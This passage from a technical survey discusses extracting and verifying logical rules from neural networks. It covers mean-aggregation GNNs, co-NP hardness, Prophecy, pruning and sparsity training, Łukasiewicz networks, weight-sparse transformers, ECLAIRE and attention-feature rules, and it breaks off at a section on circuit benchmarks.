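Morris and Horrocks (2025), in *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, studied networks that average the signals from neighbours instead of adding them. In such networks, a new fact can cancel a prediction by lowering the average, even when no weight is negative. One such network accepts an item exactly when at least half of its neighbours have a certain property. First-order logic cannot express this condition, although it is far more expressive than if-then rules.

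Dilution also limits what a sound rule can usefully require. Suppose a rule without negation asks for three neighbours with some property. Adding enough neighbours without the property makes the average almost the same as if no neighbour had it. If the rule is still sound, the three neighbours with the property were unnecessary, and a simpler rule that asks only for at least one neighbour, with or without the property, is also sound. Morris and Horrocks prove that simple rules of this kind can replace every sound rule in the class they consider.

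Checking one of these simple rules takes a single run of the network on a database containing one item with the required properties and one neighbour with no properties. The rule is sound exactly when the network predicts the rule's conclusion from this database. Some of the rules that passed were nonsensical, even in networks that performed well on test data. Since a sound rule is true of the network, proving a nonsensical rule sound shows that the network has learned something absurd.

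### How hard checking is in general

For ordinary networks, Wurm proved that deciding whether a rule holds is co-NP-complete. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has short evidence that a computer can check quickly, which here is essentially a counterexample. A "yes" answer may have no short evidence. "Complete" here, unlike for rule sets, means that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in co-NP. No method can therefore be fast in every case unless P = NP, which most experts consider unlikely.

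Wurm's proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. Solving the puzzle means deciding whether any choice of true and false for the letters satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "A or B or not C". The network has an input between 0 and 1 for each letter and a hidden unit for each clause, whose output reaches 1 when the inputs satisfy the clause and never exceeds 1. With 20 clauses, the output unit adds up the 20 clause units and subtracts 19, so it reaches 1 only if all the clauses hold. The rule "whatever the inputs, the output stays below 1" is therefore true exactly when the puzzle has no solution, and a fast way to check this rule would solve every such puzzle.

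The result covers networks of ReLUs as well as on-or-off units, and M-of-N rules as well as conjunctive ones. With ReLUs the inputs can take infinitely many values, but the search is still finite because a checker can go through the patterns of active ReLUs instead. Once the checker fixes a pattern, the network reduces to a weighted sum, and the checker can use linear programming to look for a counterexample. The number of possible patterns doubles with each additional ReLU, but good solvers rule out most of them without trying them.

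Given this result, a user should expect some checks to run out of time, and a timeout is not evidence for or against the rule. A particular check may still be quick, because some restrictions make checking easy. For example, if a network has on-or-off inputs and no negative weights between units, a conjunctive rule that requires certain inputs to be on can be checked with one run, with those inputs on and all the others off. If the network accepts that combination, it accepts every other combination to which the rule applies.

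Wurm also proves that, for a ReLU network whose output is a number, a finite set of conjunctive or M-of-N rules can determine the output on every input only if that output is always the same. Wherever the output varies smoothly, a slightly different network could satisfy the same rules. This limit applies to the exact number, such as 0.731, and not to a yes-or-no answer based on it, so it doesn't conflict with the exact lists that NN2Rules produces.

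### Handing rules to a prover

Thrun used intervals to verify extracted rules about thirty years before Wurm's work, and Morris and colleagues checked rules for soundness in 2024. Wurm is therefore mistaken when he writes that, to his knowledge, nobody had attempted to verify extracted rules before. He may still have been the first to classify how hard the checks are.

Another earlier example is Prophecy, a tool whose basic method dates from 2019. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025) describe the current version in *Prophecy*. The tool runs the network on many inputs, records the outputs of the units in a chosen layer and trains a decision tree to predict the network's answer from them. Each path through the tree that leads to only one answer becomes a rule, such as "if these hidden units are on and those are off, the network answers 2". Thrun had already suggested using a decision tree to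 propose rules for his method to check, although his tree would have learned from the network's training data.

Prophecy then passes the rule to Marabou, a program that searches for inputs satisfying a set of constraints on a network. To check the rule for 2 in a network that recognises handwritten digits, Marabou runs nine searches, one for each other digit. Each search looks for an input that satisfies the rule but gets a higher score for that digit than for 2. Any such input is a counterexample. If Marabou shows that none exists for any of the nine digits, the rule is proved.

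In one test, Marabou proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds. For a rule about the digit 2, it ruled out six of the nine alternatives and timed out on the other three, taking 20 minutes in all. The form of the rules helps explain the difference. The rule for 5 concerns the network's last layer, whose ten units apparently hold the scores of the ten digits. It requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and the score of every other digit except 9 to be below that, so only the comparison with 9 still needed proof. The rule for 2 concerns an earlier layer with 32 units, and its conditions specify only whether a unit is on or off.

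The proofs also don't cover every possible image. Prophecy restricts the search to the range of pixel values and unit outputs found among the training images that satisfy the rule. If Marabou can't prove the rule there, Prophecy shrinks the region, first fixing the layer's outputs to those of a single example and then fixing the image as well. At that last stage, the proof only confirms the network's answer on one known image, so how much a proof shows depends on the size of the region it covers.

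A proved rule may also cover only a small part of what the network accepts. On test images, the rule for 5 applied to 78% of the fives that the network recognised correctly, but the rule for 2 applied to only 18% of the twos. Gopinath and colleagues prove rules one at a time and don't try to prove that the rules together cover every case. To check coverage, a user would have to search with the solver for an image that the network classifies as a 5 but that satisfies none of the rules for 5, or estimate the omissions from a sample.

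## Training a network so that less is lost in extraction

The methods so far take a trained network as it is. Another approach changes the training so that fewer low-weight links remain when extraction starts. The rules can then be more faithful, but the network itself may perform worse.

### Weight decay and pruning

Weight decay is the mildest change. It adds a penalty to the training error $E$, usually the sum of the squared weights times a small constant $\lambda$:

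$$E' = E + \lambda \sum_i w_i^2$$

With weight decay, each training step removes a fixed share of every weight, in addition to any correction based on the training examples. If that share is 0.1% and a link makes no difference to the error, its weight falls to 37% of its original size after 1,000 steps and to 0.7% after 5,000, but never reaches zero. A link that slightly reduces the error settles at a small weight, where the benefit balances the penalty, so the light links that remain are more likely to matter.

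Weight decay can also create light links. A weight of 6 on one input adds a penalty of $36\lambda$, but if six inputs always agree, a weight of 1 on each has the same effect and adds only $6\lambda$ in total. In the burglar alarm, weight decay would spread the evidence that someone is at home over the phone, the kettle and any other inputs correlated with them. A penalty on the absolute values of the weights, rather than their squares, is the same whether the weight is on one input or spread over six. It also shrinks each weight by a constant amount at each step, so it can bring a weight to exactly zero.

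Pruning deletes light links, and retraining then lets the remaining links make up for the loss. In the MofN example, dropping ten light links and lowering the threshold turned one unit into "3 of 4", which gave a different answer from the original unit on 4.3% of inputs. As a rule extracted from the original unit, "3 of 4" therefore has a fidelity of 95.7%. If someone prunes the unit itself this way and uses the pruned version, the same rule has a fidelity of 100%, because the pruned unit gives the same answers as the rule. If the original unit was right on all the inputs where the answer changed, accuracy has fallen by 4.3 percentage points. If the light links had only picked up coincidences, accuracy may have risen.

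In *Improving Rule Extraction from Neural Networks by Modifying Hidden Layer Representation*, Huynh combined weight decay and pruning with a third measure. After training with weight decay, he deleted links into the hidden units, starting with the lightest, until accuracy on a separate set of examples fell below a limit. On four datasets this removed 37% to 50% of those links, so weight decay alone had left many that the network could do without.

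Huynh's third measure was an extra training term that rewards keeping the hidden units' outputs for different examples far apart. Outputs between 0 and 1 are furthest apart at the two ends of the range, so the term pushes units towards being fully on or fully off, which reduces the errors from rounding graded signals. In the earlier example, the rule counted two hidden outputs of 0.88 as 1, but they left the seven-link unit just short of its threshold, whereas outputs of 0.95 would have switched it on.

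| Dataset | Rules, ordinary training | Rules, with the extra term | Rule accuracy, ordinary | Rule accuracy, with the extra term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 70 | 42 | 85.2% | 85.5% |
| Yeast | 91 | 75 | 51.9% | 52.0% |
| Nursery | 192 | 137 | 87.9% | 87.5% |
| Splice junctions | 567 | 268 | 92.0% | 90.4% |

Both columns of results include weight decay and pruning, so the differences come from the extra term. On a fifth dataset, accuracy fell as the term grew stronger, and Huynh left that dataset out of the comparison. He reports accuracy, not fidelity, so the table can't show whether the shorter rule sets match their networks better.

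The splice-junction networks show that the number of links can be a poor guide to the number of rules. With the extra term, pruning could remove only 9% of their links, compared with 50% without it, yet the number of rules fell by more than half. Clear-cut hidden units evidently did more to shorten the rules than having fewer links.

### Pulling weights into clusters

MofN groups similar weights after training, and its averaging causes errors when the weights in a group aren't really equal. Soft weight-sharing, a method due to Nowlan and Hinton, forms the groups during training. It treats the weights as if they came from a few bell-shaped clusters and penalises any weight that fits none of them well:

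$$E' = E - \lambda \sum_i \log \sum_j \pi_j\, \mathcal{N}(w_i;\, \mu_j, \sigma_j)$$

Here $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the centre and width of cluster $j$, $\pi_j$ is its share of the weights, and $\mathcal{N}$ is the height of the bell curve at $w_i$. Training adjusts the clusters along with the weights. With a single cluster fixed at zero, the penalty reduces to weight decay. With several clusters, a large weight can stay large because the nearest centre pulls on it more strongly than the others.

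In the earlier example, averaging four links of 3.1, 3.3, 3.3 and 3.5 made a rule miss an input on which the heaviest three, totaling 10.1, just exceeded the unit's threshold of 10. If training had drawn all four weights to their average of 3.3, those three links would have totaled only 9.9 and the unit would have stayed off, matching the rule. The training examples may or may not settle whether the unit should switch on for that input.

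In *Learning Symbolic Rules Using Artificial Neural Networks* (1993), Craven and Shavlik trained networks with soft weight-sharing, which clusters the weights, and then extracted rules with MofN. Until then, MofN had worked only on networks built from existing rules, whose weights start out in groups. The extracted rules were more accurate on new examples than those of the decision-tree learner C4.5, and Craven and Shavlik considered them reasonably comprehensible. MofN is therefore useful even without existing rules to start from. But the comparison with C4.5 measured accuracy, and showing how much fidelity the clustering gained would require comparing the rules' answers with the networks' own.

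### Whole-number weights

The strictest approach allows each weight only the values −1, 0 and 1. A link then either counts fully or doesn't exist, so there are no light links to leave out. In *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, Carlos Leandro trains such networks with units whose output is

$$z = \min\left(1, \max\left(0, \sum_i w_i x_i - \theta\right)\right)$$

The output rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 and stays flat on either side. Łukasiewicz logic, which allows degrees of truth between 0 and 1, uses the same arithmetic. "Not $x$" is $1 - x$, "$x$ and $y$" is $\max(0, x+y-1)$, and "$x$ or $y$" is $\min(1, x+y)$.

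A unit with $p$ links of weight 1, $n$ links of weight −1 and a threshold of $p - 1$ computes "and" over all its inputs, with the negatively weighted ones negated. "And" adds up the truth values of all $p + n$ conditions and subtracts $p + n - 1$. Each negated input $x$ contributes $1 - x$, so the 1s add up to $n$ and cancel the $n$ being subtracted, which leaves the unit's own formula. By the same argument, a threshold of $-n$ gives "or". The burglar alarm needs weights of 1, 1 and −1 and a threshold of 1. An open door and movement then give an output of $2 - 1 = 1$, and the owner's code lowers it to 0.

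At any other threshold, the unit is not a single connective. Leandro's method then splits it into a tree of two-input units and keeps the closest tree, which may only approximate the original. With on-or-off inputs, this loss is avoidable because an M-of-N rule describes any unit of this kind without error. For example, a unit with three links of weight 1 and a threshold of 1 outputs 1 when at least two inputs are on and 0 otherwise, which is exactly the rule "2 of 3".

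The score that Leandro uses for approximate formulas, $\lambda = e^{-\text{mean error}}$, also has to be interpreted carefully, because with on-or-off answers a formula that is always wrong still scores 0.37. One that is wrong half the time scores 0.61, and a perfect match scores 1.

Training is the hard part, because the usual procedure changes weights by small amounts and whole numbers don't allow that. Leandro compared three strategies:

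- Levenberg–Marquardt training uses information about the curvature of the error to take large steps, and succeeds only if it ends near whole numbers. Leandro combined it with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.
- Straight-through estimation keeps a fractional copy of every weight but computes answers with a rounded one. A weight smaller than a third in size counts as 0, and any other as 1 or −1.
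- Proximal regularisation first trains normally, then adds penalties meant to draw weights to −1, 0 or 1.

The penalty in the third strategy includes the term $w^2(1-w^2)$. Its only minimum is at zero, although Leandro describes it as a well around each target. At 1 the term is still falling, so it pushes weights past 1, and a final step has to clip them.

The table gives the average test accuracy over ten trials, and how often Levenberg–Marquardt training reached whole numbers. The other two strategies always do.

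| Dataset | Levenberg–Marquardt | Straight-through | Proximal | Levenberg–Marquardt trials reaching whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 66.8% | 66.5% | 66.0% | 6 |
| Heart disease | 57.0% | 60.7% | 60.0% | 9 |
| MONK-1 | 56.5% | 60.0% | 55.8% | 7 |
| MONK-2 | 63.1% | 70.4% | 67.1% | 7 |
| MONK-3 | 71.4% | 63.2% | 47.2% | 10 |
| Breast cancer | 63.2% (before rounding) | 57.2% | 63.2% | 0 |

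These are poor results. On every dataset except MONK-1, all ten proximal networks gave the same answer to every input, because the penalty had removed the useful weights too. The best strategy beat that constant answer by only 0.7 points on heart disease and 3.3 points on MONK-2. MONK-1, which four short rules define, has evenly balanced classes, so 60% is not far above guessing.

The difficulty in such tasks is finding the right whole numbers, not a weakness in the logic. Leandro also trained networks on truth tables made from two Łukasiewicz formulas, for which a perfect network certainly exists. Levenberg–Marquardt training found it in one of ten trials for the first formula and five of ten for the second.

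In one notably successful MONK-3 trial, the network reached whole numbers after six steps, and every unit had a suitable threshold. The formula read from it accepts an imaginary robot if two inputs, one for body shape and one for jacket colour, are both off. It is right on 97.2% of the test examples, but the average over the ten trials was 71.4%.

Leandro attributes the remaining 2.8% to wrong labels in the data, but in MONK-3 the wrong labels are in the training examples. Under the correct definition, a robot belongs if either its body isn't octagonal and its jacket isn't blue, or its jacket is green and it holds a sword. A formula that covers only the first condition misses the 12 robots in 432 (2.8%) with an octagonal body, a green jacket and a sword. The formula describes the network exactly, but the network failed to learn the rarer part of the rule.

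A formula for heart disease uses five of 22 features, and every unit in it passes the threshold test, so it is also exact. Leandro reports that the formula was right for 85.0% of test patients and came from a proximal trial. But the ten proximal trials in the table all scored 60.0%, so either the formula came from another run or one of the figures is wrong.

An exact formula can still mislead someone who reads "and" in the everyday sense. If ten conditions are each true to degree 0.9, most people would call the combination nearly true, but its truth value in Łukasiewicz logic is $10 \times 0.9 - 9 = 0$. The small shortfalls add up, just as low-weight links do. The formula includes this cumulative effect, but readers have to calculate the result to see it.

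Residual connections help training, since Levenberg–Marquardt training without them never reached whole numbers on the heart data. They also provide a narrow guarantee about the unit that joins a layer's output to its input. This unit has two links of weight 1, so a threshold of 1 makes it "and" and a threshold of 0 makes it "or", whatever the layer computes. The layer itself may still have no exact formula.

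### Language models with few links

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried a similar idea on a much larger scale in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each part of the model to zero, which amounts to pruning and retraining thousands of times. The share of weights they kept fell gradually during the first half of training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

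In the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao explains that weights were chosen because zeroing them is a straightforward way to ensure that no "interference weights" remain. These are weak links through which unrelated parts of a model disturb each other. He adds that zeroing weights comes at "a terrible cost".

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, a set of units and links that can do the task while everything else stays fixed at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicts code equally well. The circuit for closing strings has nine links. An early layer detects a quotation mark and its kind, and a later part of the model finds that mark and copies its kind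 to the end of the string.

Even here, extraction leaves out links. The explanation uses nine of the 41 links between that circuit's main components and the rest of the model. In a circuit that counts nested brackets, the main components have 283 such links.

Gao and colleagues gave the bracket circuit a demanding test by using it to predict a mistake in the full model. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text, so they expected a very long list to dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The full model made that mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

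With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made the models worse at predicting code. Making a model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both its predictions and its circuits, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability. Some of this inefficiency is permanent, because chips multiply full blocks of numbers far more efficiently than scattered ones. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, still lists this as a challenge.

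Small circuits can also misrepresent the full model. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment with short children's stories. One task was to continue sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her". The two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The full model was right 81% of the time even when both names had the same gender, so it must have used the first name. Of 100 searches, 77 found a circuit that met the target on the original sentences, but many of those circuits almost always failed when the genders matched.

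Drori also found a circuit of about 30 units for a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "when" after a girl's name and "is" after a boy's. The sensible version of the task took about ten units. He attributes this result to the search for circuits, not to sparse training. He had set the removed units to zero instead of their average, and thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits of about 100 units each.

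Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights rather than circuits. They deleted one weight at a time and had a language model describe the inputs on which the deletion mattered. A description passed if restoring the weight only on the inputs it described undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it only on all other inputs undid at most 25%. On fresh text, 15% of the nonzero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' models reliably passed, as did 9.6% in a sparse model of Drori's. In two ordinary models, the figures were 1.5% and 0.4%. Sparsity helped, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no short description that reliably passed.

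A less demanding alternative limits how many units are on at once, without restricting the weights. The main model in *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) allows only eight of the 8,192 units in each layer's main block to be on for any word. A sum over omitted links from that block therefore has at most eight nonzero terms, though which terms these are depends on the input. The model predicts text about as well as an ordinary one with 1,024 units per layer, so it needs eight times as many units for similar performance. A language model given a description of a unit was 87% accurate at identifying which passages switch that unit on, compared with 61% for the ordinary model's units and 50% for guessing.

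### Which network the rules describe

Rules extracted from a retrained network describe that network, not the original. If the rules disagree with the retrained network on a share $a$ of inputs, and the retrained network disagrees with the original on a share $b$, the rules can disagree with the original on a share as large as $a + b$. If the rules match the retrained network exactly, $a$ is zero and the disagreement is $b$, which can be large even when the two networks have similar accuracy.

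$b$ hardly matters to someone who can put the new network into service, though they have to accept any loss of accuracy. If the original network stays in use, an auditor has to measure $b$ by running both networks on the same inputs.

Training can also keep $b$ small directly. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) started from finished language models and removed connections between text positions, which determine which earlier words the model draws on. They set a limit on the prediction error in advance, and training removed as many connections as possible within that limit. Rewarding agreement with the original model's predictions made training more stable. A model with 7 billion weights kept 0.44% of these connections, and its error rose from 2.25 to about 2.29, so it gave the correct next word about 4% less probability on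 average. The weights remain dense, so this simplifies only part of the model.

Gao and colleagues tried to connect a sparse model to an ordinary one, which they left unchanged. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate the signals in each layer of one model into those of the other. They then altered the sparse model's signal for the kind of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the ordinary model. This steeply raised the ordinary model's probability of closing a double-quoted string with a single quote. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, showed a weaker effect. They call these results preliminary.

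## Extracting rules from deep networks and language models

Networks in the 1990s usually had one hidden layer and binary inputs. Current networks have many layers, far more links into each unit, and signals that can take any value. Each difference makes it harder to extract faithful rules.

The more light links a rule omits, the larger their typical total. In the earlier unit with one heavy link of weight 1 and 401 light links of weight 0.05, a rule that keeps only the heavy link is wrong on 16% of inputs. With 40,100 light links of the same weight, the typical omitted total would be 10 instead of 1, and the rule would be wrong on 46% of inputs. Wider layers usually have smaller weights, so the effect is milder in real networks.

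When rules are chained, their disagreement with the network can't exceed the sum of the individual rules' error rates, but this guarantee weakens as layers are added. Ten hidden units at 1.5% each gave a useful limit of 15%. At the same error rate, a network with 248 hidden units in five layers has a limit of 372%, which is uninformative because disagreement can't exceed 100% anyway. Errors can also grow or shrink from layer to layer, so anyone who chains rules has to measure the fidelity of the whole chain.

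Graded signals cause errors even when a rule omits no links. Suppose a unit accepts when $x + y > 1$, where $x$ and $y$ can be anything between 0 and 1. The rule "if $x > 0.5$ and $y > 0.5$" is never wrong when it applies, but it misses half of what the unit accepts. Adding rules of this form with evenly spaced cut-off points reduces the misses, but it takes 49 such rules to bring them down to 2% of what the unit accepts.

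### Replacing whole rules instead of single conditions

Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen introduced DeepRED in 2016 for networks with several hidden layers. It works backwards from the output. A decision tree learns to predict the network's answer from the last hidden layer, which gives rules such as "if unit 3 is above 0.2 and unit 7 is at most 0.5, then yes". DeepRED then grows a separate tree for each condition to predict it from the previous layer. If each tree gives ten rules, there are 100 ways to combine a rule for unit 3 with one for unit 7. If each combination has four conditions and the next step again finds ten rules per condition, the original rule becomes a million rules.

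Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, avoid this multiplication by replacing a rule's whole if-part at once. Their method, ECLAIRE, treats each hidden layer independently:

1. It runs the training examples through the network and grows a tree that predicts the network's answer from the layer's signals. Each path through the tree is a rule.
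2. For each rule, it marks the examples that satisfy the whole if-part, then grows a second tree that predicts these marks from the network's original inputs.
3. It keeps the paths in the second tree that lead to "satisfied" and gives them the conclusion of the rule they replace.

ECLAIRE pools the rules from all layers into a final set. It chooses the answer by a vote among the rules that apply, or uses a default when none does. If the second tree gives ten rules, the original rule becomes only ten rules. ECLAIRE approximates only twice between the answer and the inputs, however deep the network is, while DeepRED adds an approximation for every layer.

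The literature classes ECLAIRE as a unit-by-unit method, but it uses only the layers' activations, not their weights. Small influences are left out of the rules when no tree splits on them. As with a black-box method, the user cannot see which links were discarded.

The table gives average fidelity, with the average number of rules in brackets. The black-box tree learns to predict the network's outputs directly from the network's inputs. The version of DeepRED in the table uses a newer tree learner than the original.

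| Task | ECLAIRE | DeepRED | Black-box tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one of two numbers rounds to 1 | 91.4% (87) | 88.1% (9,150) | 53.0% (1) |
| Breast cancer, receptor type | 94.7% (48) | 92.3% (4,141) | 93.0% (22) |
| Breast cancer, tissue type | 89.4% (30) | 89.3% (599) | 89.3% (13) |
| Gamma rays | 87.4% (396) | 81.0% (5,143) | 85.4% (58) |
| Neutrinos | 94.6% (1,485) | 86.4% (263) | 94.1% (151) |
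| Letters of the alphabet | 55.7% (1,219) | 4.1% (16,203) | 60.3% (468) |

ECLAIRE is at least as faithful as DeepRED on every task, usually with far fewer rules. The case for looking inside the network is weaker overall, though very strong on the first task. There, knowing how one number rounds leaves the answer evenly split, so a tree that chooses one condition at a time has no useful first condition, but the hidden layers have already combined the two numbers. On the next four tasks, ECLAIRE gains at most two points over the black-box tree and needs two to ten times as many rules. For tissue type, 91.3% of the examples belong to one class. If the network's answers are split in the same way, always giving the most common answer would match the network more often than any of these rule sets does.

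On the letters, the choice of tree learner mattered much more than access to the hidden layers. A different learner raised ECLAIRE's fidelity to 85.3%, with 3,706 rules, and the black-box tree's to 85.2%, with 1,094 rules. All these figures are probably a little high, because Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tried several settings for each method and reported the one that did best on the test examples.

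They varied the minimum number of examples that a branch of a tree must hold before the tree can split it further. Raising this minimum cuts the number of rules sharply but can lower fidelity. Conditions that take many weak signals to satisfy usually apply to few examples, so their rules are likely to be among the first to disappear. On the neutrino data, ECLAIRE's minimum was 0.08% of the training examples. For DeepRED, the researchers tried only minimums of 2% or more so that it would finish within their six-hour limit, and 3% gave the best result. These high minimums help explain DeepRED's short rule set and low fidelity.

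Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues recommend a minimum between 0.001% and 0.01% of the training examples, but the best settings for ECLAIRE in their own table are all higher. On the neutrino data, any minimum below 0.05% took more than six hours, so it makes sense to try a range of values. Extracting from fewer examples also shortens the rule set. On the neutrino data, using half of the examples halved the number of rules and lowered fidelity by at most half a point.

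### M-of-N rules for image networks

Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, went back to reading rules off individual units. To explain a unit, they first choose a cut-off that turns its graded output into a yes or no, picking the one that reveals most about the network's final answer. They then choose a cut-off for each of the unit's inputs in a similar way and negate the inputs with negative weights. Finally, they sort the inputs by the size of their weights and, for every N, test every M-of-N rule on the N heaviest. The best rule $R$ is the one with the lowest loss:

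$$L(R) = E(R) + \beta\, C(R), \qquad C(R) = \frac{\log\left[M\binom{N}{M}\right]}{\log\left[\text{largest value possible for the unit}\right]}$$

$E$ is the share of test inputs on which the rule and the unit disagree. It counts errors of both omission and commission, although Odense and d'Avila Garcez call it a measure of soundness. $C$ measures complexity on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how heavily complexity counts. The complexity of an M-of-N rule depends on how many antecedents the equivalent conjunctive rules would have, so for a unit with eleven inputs, "at least 6 of 11" has the maximum complexity of 1, even though the rule is easy to understand.

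One unit in a network that recognises clothes receives a patch of 5 × 5 pixels. With little penalty on complexity, the best rule is a 5-of-13 rule with an error of 0.025. A mild penalty gives a 3-of-4 rule with an error of 0.043, and a heavy one gives a single condition with an error of 0.13. (The paper prints these errors as percentages, but they are probably fractions, since it also prints "0.013%" for an error its table gives as 1.3%.) The three rules have complexity scores of about 0.49, 0.14 and 0. Of the three, the 3-of-4 rule has the lowest loss when the penalty weight $\beta$ is between about 0.05 and 0.63.

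The main experiment used networks that recognise handwritten digits, with two layers of image filters, a layer of 128 units and a final layer with one unit per digit. Odense and d'Avila Garcez gave each rule the true signals from the previous layer, so the results show how well rules describe each layer without errors carried over from earlier layers. Only the final layer had rules that were both short and accurate, with an average error of 1.3%. Each unit in that layer stands for one of ten digits, so a rule that never holds would probably be wrong about 10% of the time. The extracted rules therefore captured most of what the units do.

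The third layer was the hardest to describe. Odense and d'Avila Garcez believe the main reason is that its units have many inputs that are individually too weak to be included in a rule, but "collectively they add enough noise" to change the output. Towell and Shavlik gave the same explanation in 1993 for earlier networks, and it is still untested here. The rules also give all their inputs equal weight and reduce graded signals to yes or no, and either simplification could explain the difficulty. Making these changes to the network one at a time would separate the causes.

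Units whose outputs level off at both ends could be described by much simpler rules than ReLUs with the same error. In a third network, the first three layers learned to reconstruct images before the final layer learned to name digits. This training generally made the hidden layers easier to describe, but no rule of any length described the final layer accurately. Yet the paper's abstract lists this kind of network among those with an easily explained final layer.

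Odense and d'Avila Garcez also tried 1,000 images altered slightly to fool the digit network. The network got all of them wrong, while the most complex rules for its final layer got 376 right. As in the 1990s, simplification seems to have removed some of the network's mistakes. But because the rules disagreed with the network on at least those 376 images, their fidelity was at most 62.4%, and an auditor who relied on them would underestimate how easy the network is to fool.

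### Rules for attention in a language model

Language models add a kind of link that older networks didn't have. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each token, an attention head assigns shares that add up to 1 to that token and the earlier ones, then adds up their contributions in proportion to those shares. Single units in these models seldom have a clear meaning, so researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the model's signals as a sum of a few active "features" chosen from thousands.

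*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) gives rules for when attention features become active in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The basic rule, a skip-gram, requires one input feature at an earlier token and another at the current one. For example, one feature becomes active at "then" if "If" came earlier. The rule's strength depends on how much "then" attends to "If" and how strongly "If" promotes the feature, both computed from the model's weights. A full description of a feature lists several skip-grams, any one of which is enough to activate it.

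The 24,576 possible input features form about 604 million pairs. Friedman and colleagues narrow these to 10,000 by weight, then rank them either by weight or by how much a small change to each pair would affect the feature on sample texts. They report that around 100 skip-grams describe most features well, though the descriptions get worse in later layers. Ranking by effect found more of the active cases with fewer rules but produced more false alarms.

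The test makes errors of both kinds look rarer than they are in ordinary text. Half of the test cases were those that activated the feature most strongly, so the test includes hardly any cases that barely activate it, where the omitted pairs are most likely to decide the result. The other half were random passages in which the feature was inactive, and Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that these seldom include near misses. The even split also lowers the commission rate, the share of the rules' matches in which the feature is inactive. If the rules match 95% of active cases and 5% of inactive ones, the commission rate is 5% in a balanced test but 84% when the feature is active in only one case in a hundred.

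Friedman and colleagues also found "absence rules", in which a token suppresses a feature. For example, one feature becomes active at "com" after "://", at the end of a web address, unless "twitter" also appears. A rule that omits this exception makes errors of commission. For the features they examined, between 5% and 25% of the texts that matched a skip-gram also contained a suppressing token. They report in one place that over a quarter of first-layer features have such an exception, and in another that over a third do. They also say that exceptions become more common in later layers.

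Unlike the opposing links in the burglar alarm, these exceptions work by drawing attention away from other tokens. The score for "twitter" is −0.007, compared with 0.119 for "://", so "twitter" has almost no direct effect. Suppose "://" has 3 units of attention and all other tokens together have 2, so its share is 60%. If "twitter" adds 5 units, the share of "://" falls to 30%, which may be too little to activate the feature. A method that discards inputs that contribute little to the sum would discard "twitter" and miss the exception. Some features also depend on counts. One is more active when "games" appears several times, which a rule that only checks whether the word is present can't express.

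### Noise that a proof can't ignore

Gross and colleagues tried to prove how accurately their small transformers output the largest of four numbers. Leftover terms made this difficult, a problem they call "compounding structureless noise". The attention scores in these networks come from multiplying four tables of weights. After they removed the main patterns from each table, what remained looked random. In the network they studied most closely, the product of the four remainders changed the difference between any two attention scores by less than 1.85.

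Multiplying out the tables shows this directly but makes the proof longer. A shorter proof has to limit the size of each remainder separately and assume that the remainders combine in the worst way. One such method gave a limit of about 43, and another that needs less computation gave 2,732, nearly 1,500 times the true value. Overestimating each of the four tables by a factor of about six is enough to produce an error that large. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel in practice.

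Like the low-weight links of 1993, this noise consists of many small terms that a short description leaves out, and the result depends on whether they cancel. However, in a unit whose on-or-off inputs can vary freely, some input produces the worst case, while no input to the transformer produces the 2,732. That figure reflects only what the shorter proof leaves uncalculated. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents these proofs as a way to assess how accurate and simple an explanation is. But a guarantee may be weak either because the explanation omits something important or because it omits noise that always cancels, and only testing the network can distinguish the two cases.

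*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) applies the approach to a model with 33 million weights that writes children's stories. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that describes several layers with one set of features. For each unit in one layer, the researchers kept only the feature with the largest contribution and set the others to zero. This preserved 10% of the performance that the full set of features preserved. On average, the largest feature made up 30% of the total size of the contributions, so this simplification discarded most of the influence.

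They then retrained the crosscoder with a penalty on every contribution except the largest, and the share preserved rose to 63%. The penalty changes only the description, not the language model, which is an advantage over training a sparser network if the original model has to stay in use. Even with all its features, however, the standard crosscoder preserved over 90% of the first layer's contribution to performance but only 13% of the last layer's. The method gives usable guarantees for single layers but not yet for a whole model.

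### Keeping only the strongest connections

Researchers also look for circuits in larger models. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of finding them, treats everything that one attention head or layer sends to another as a single connection, which is much coarser than a single weight. The usual test runs the model on a prompt altered to remove the information needed for the task, then restores the original signals only on the circuit's connections. A faithfulness score of 1 means that this fully restores the model's original preference for the right answer, 0 means that it restores none of it, and a negative score means that the circuit pushes the model towards the wrong answer.

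The results vary widely:

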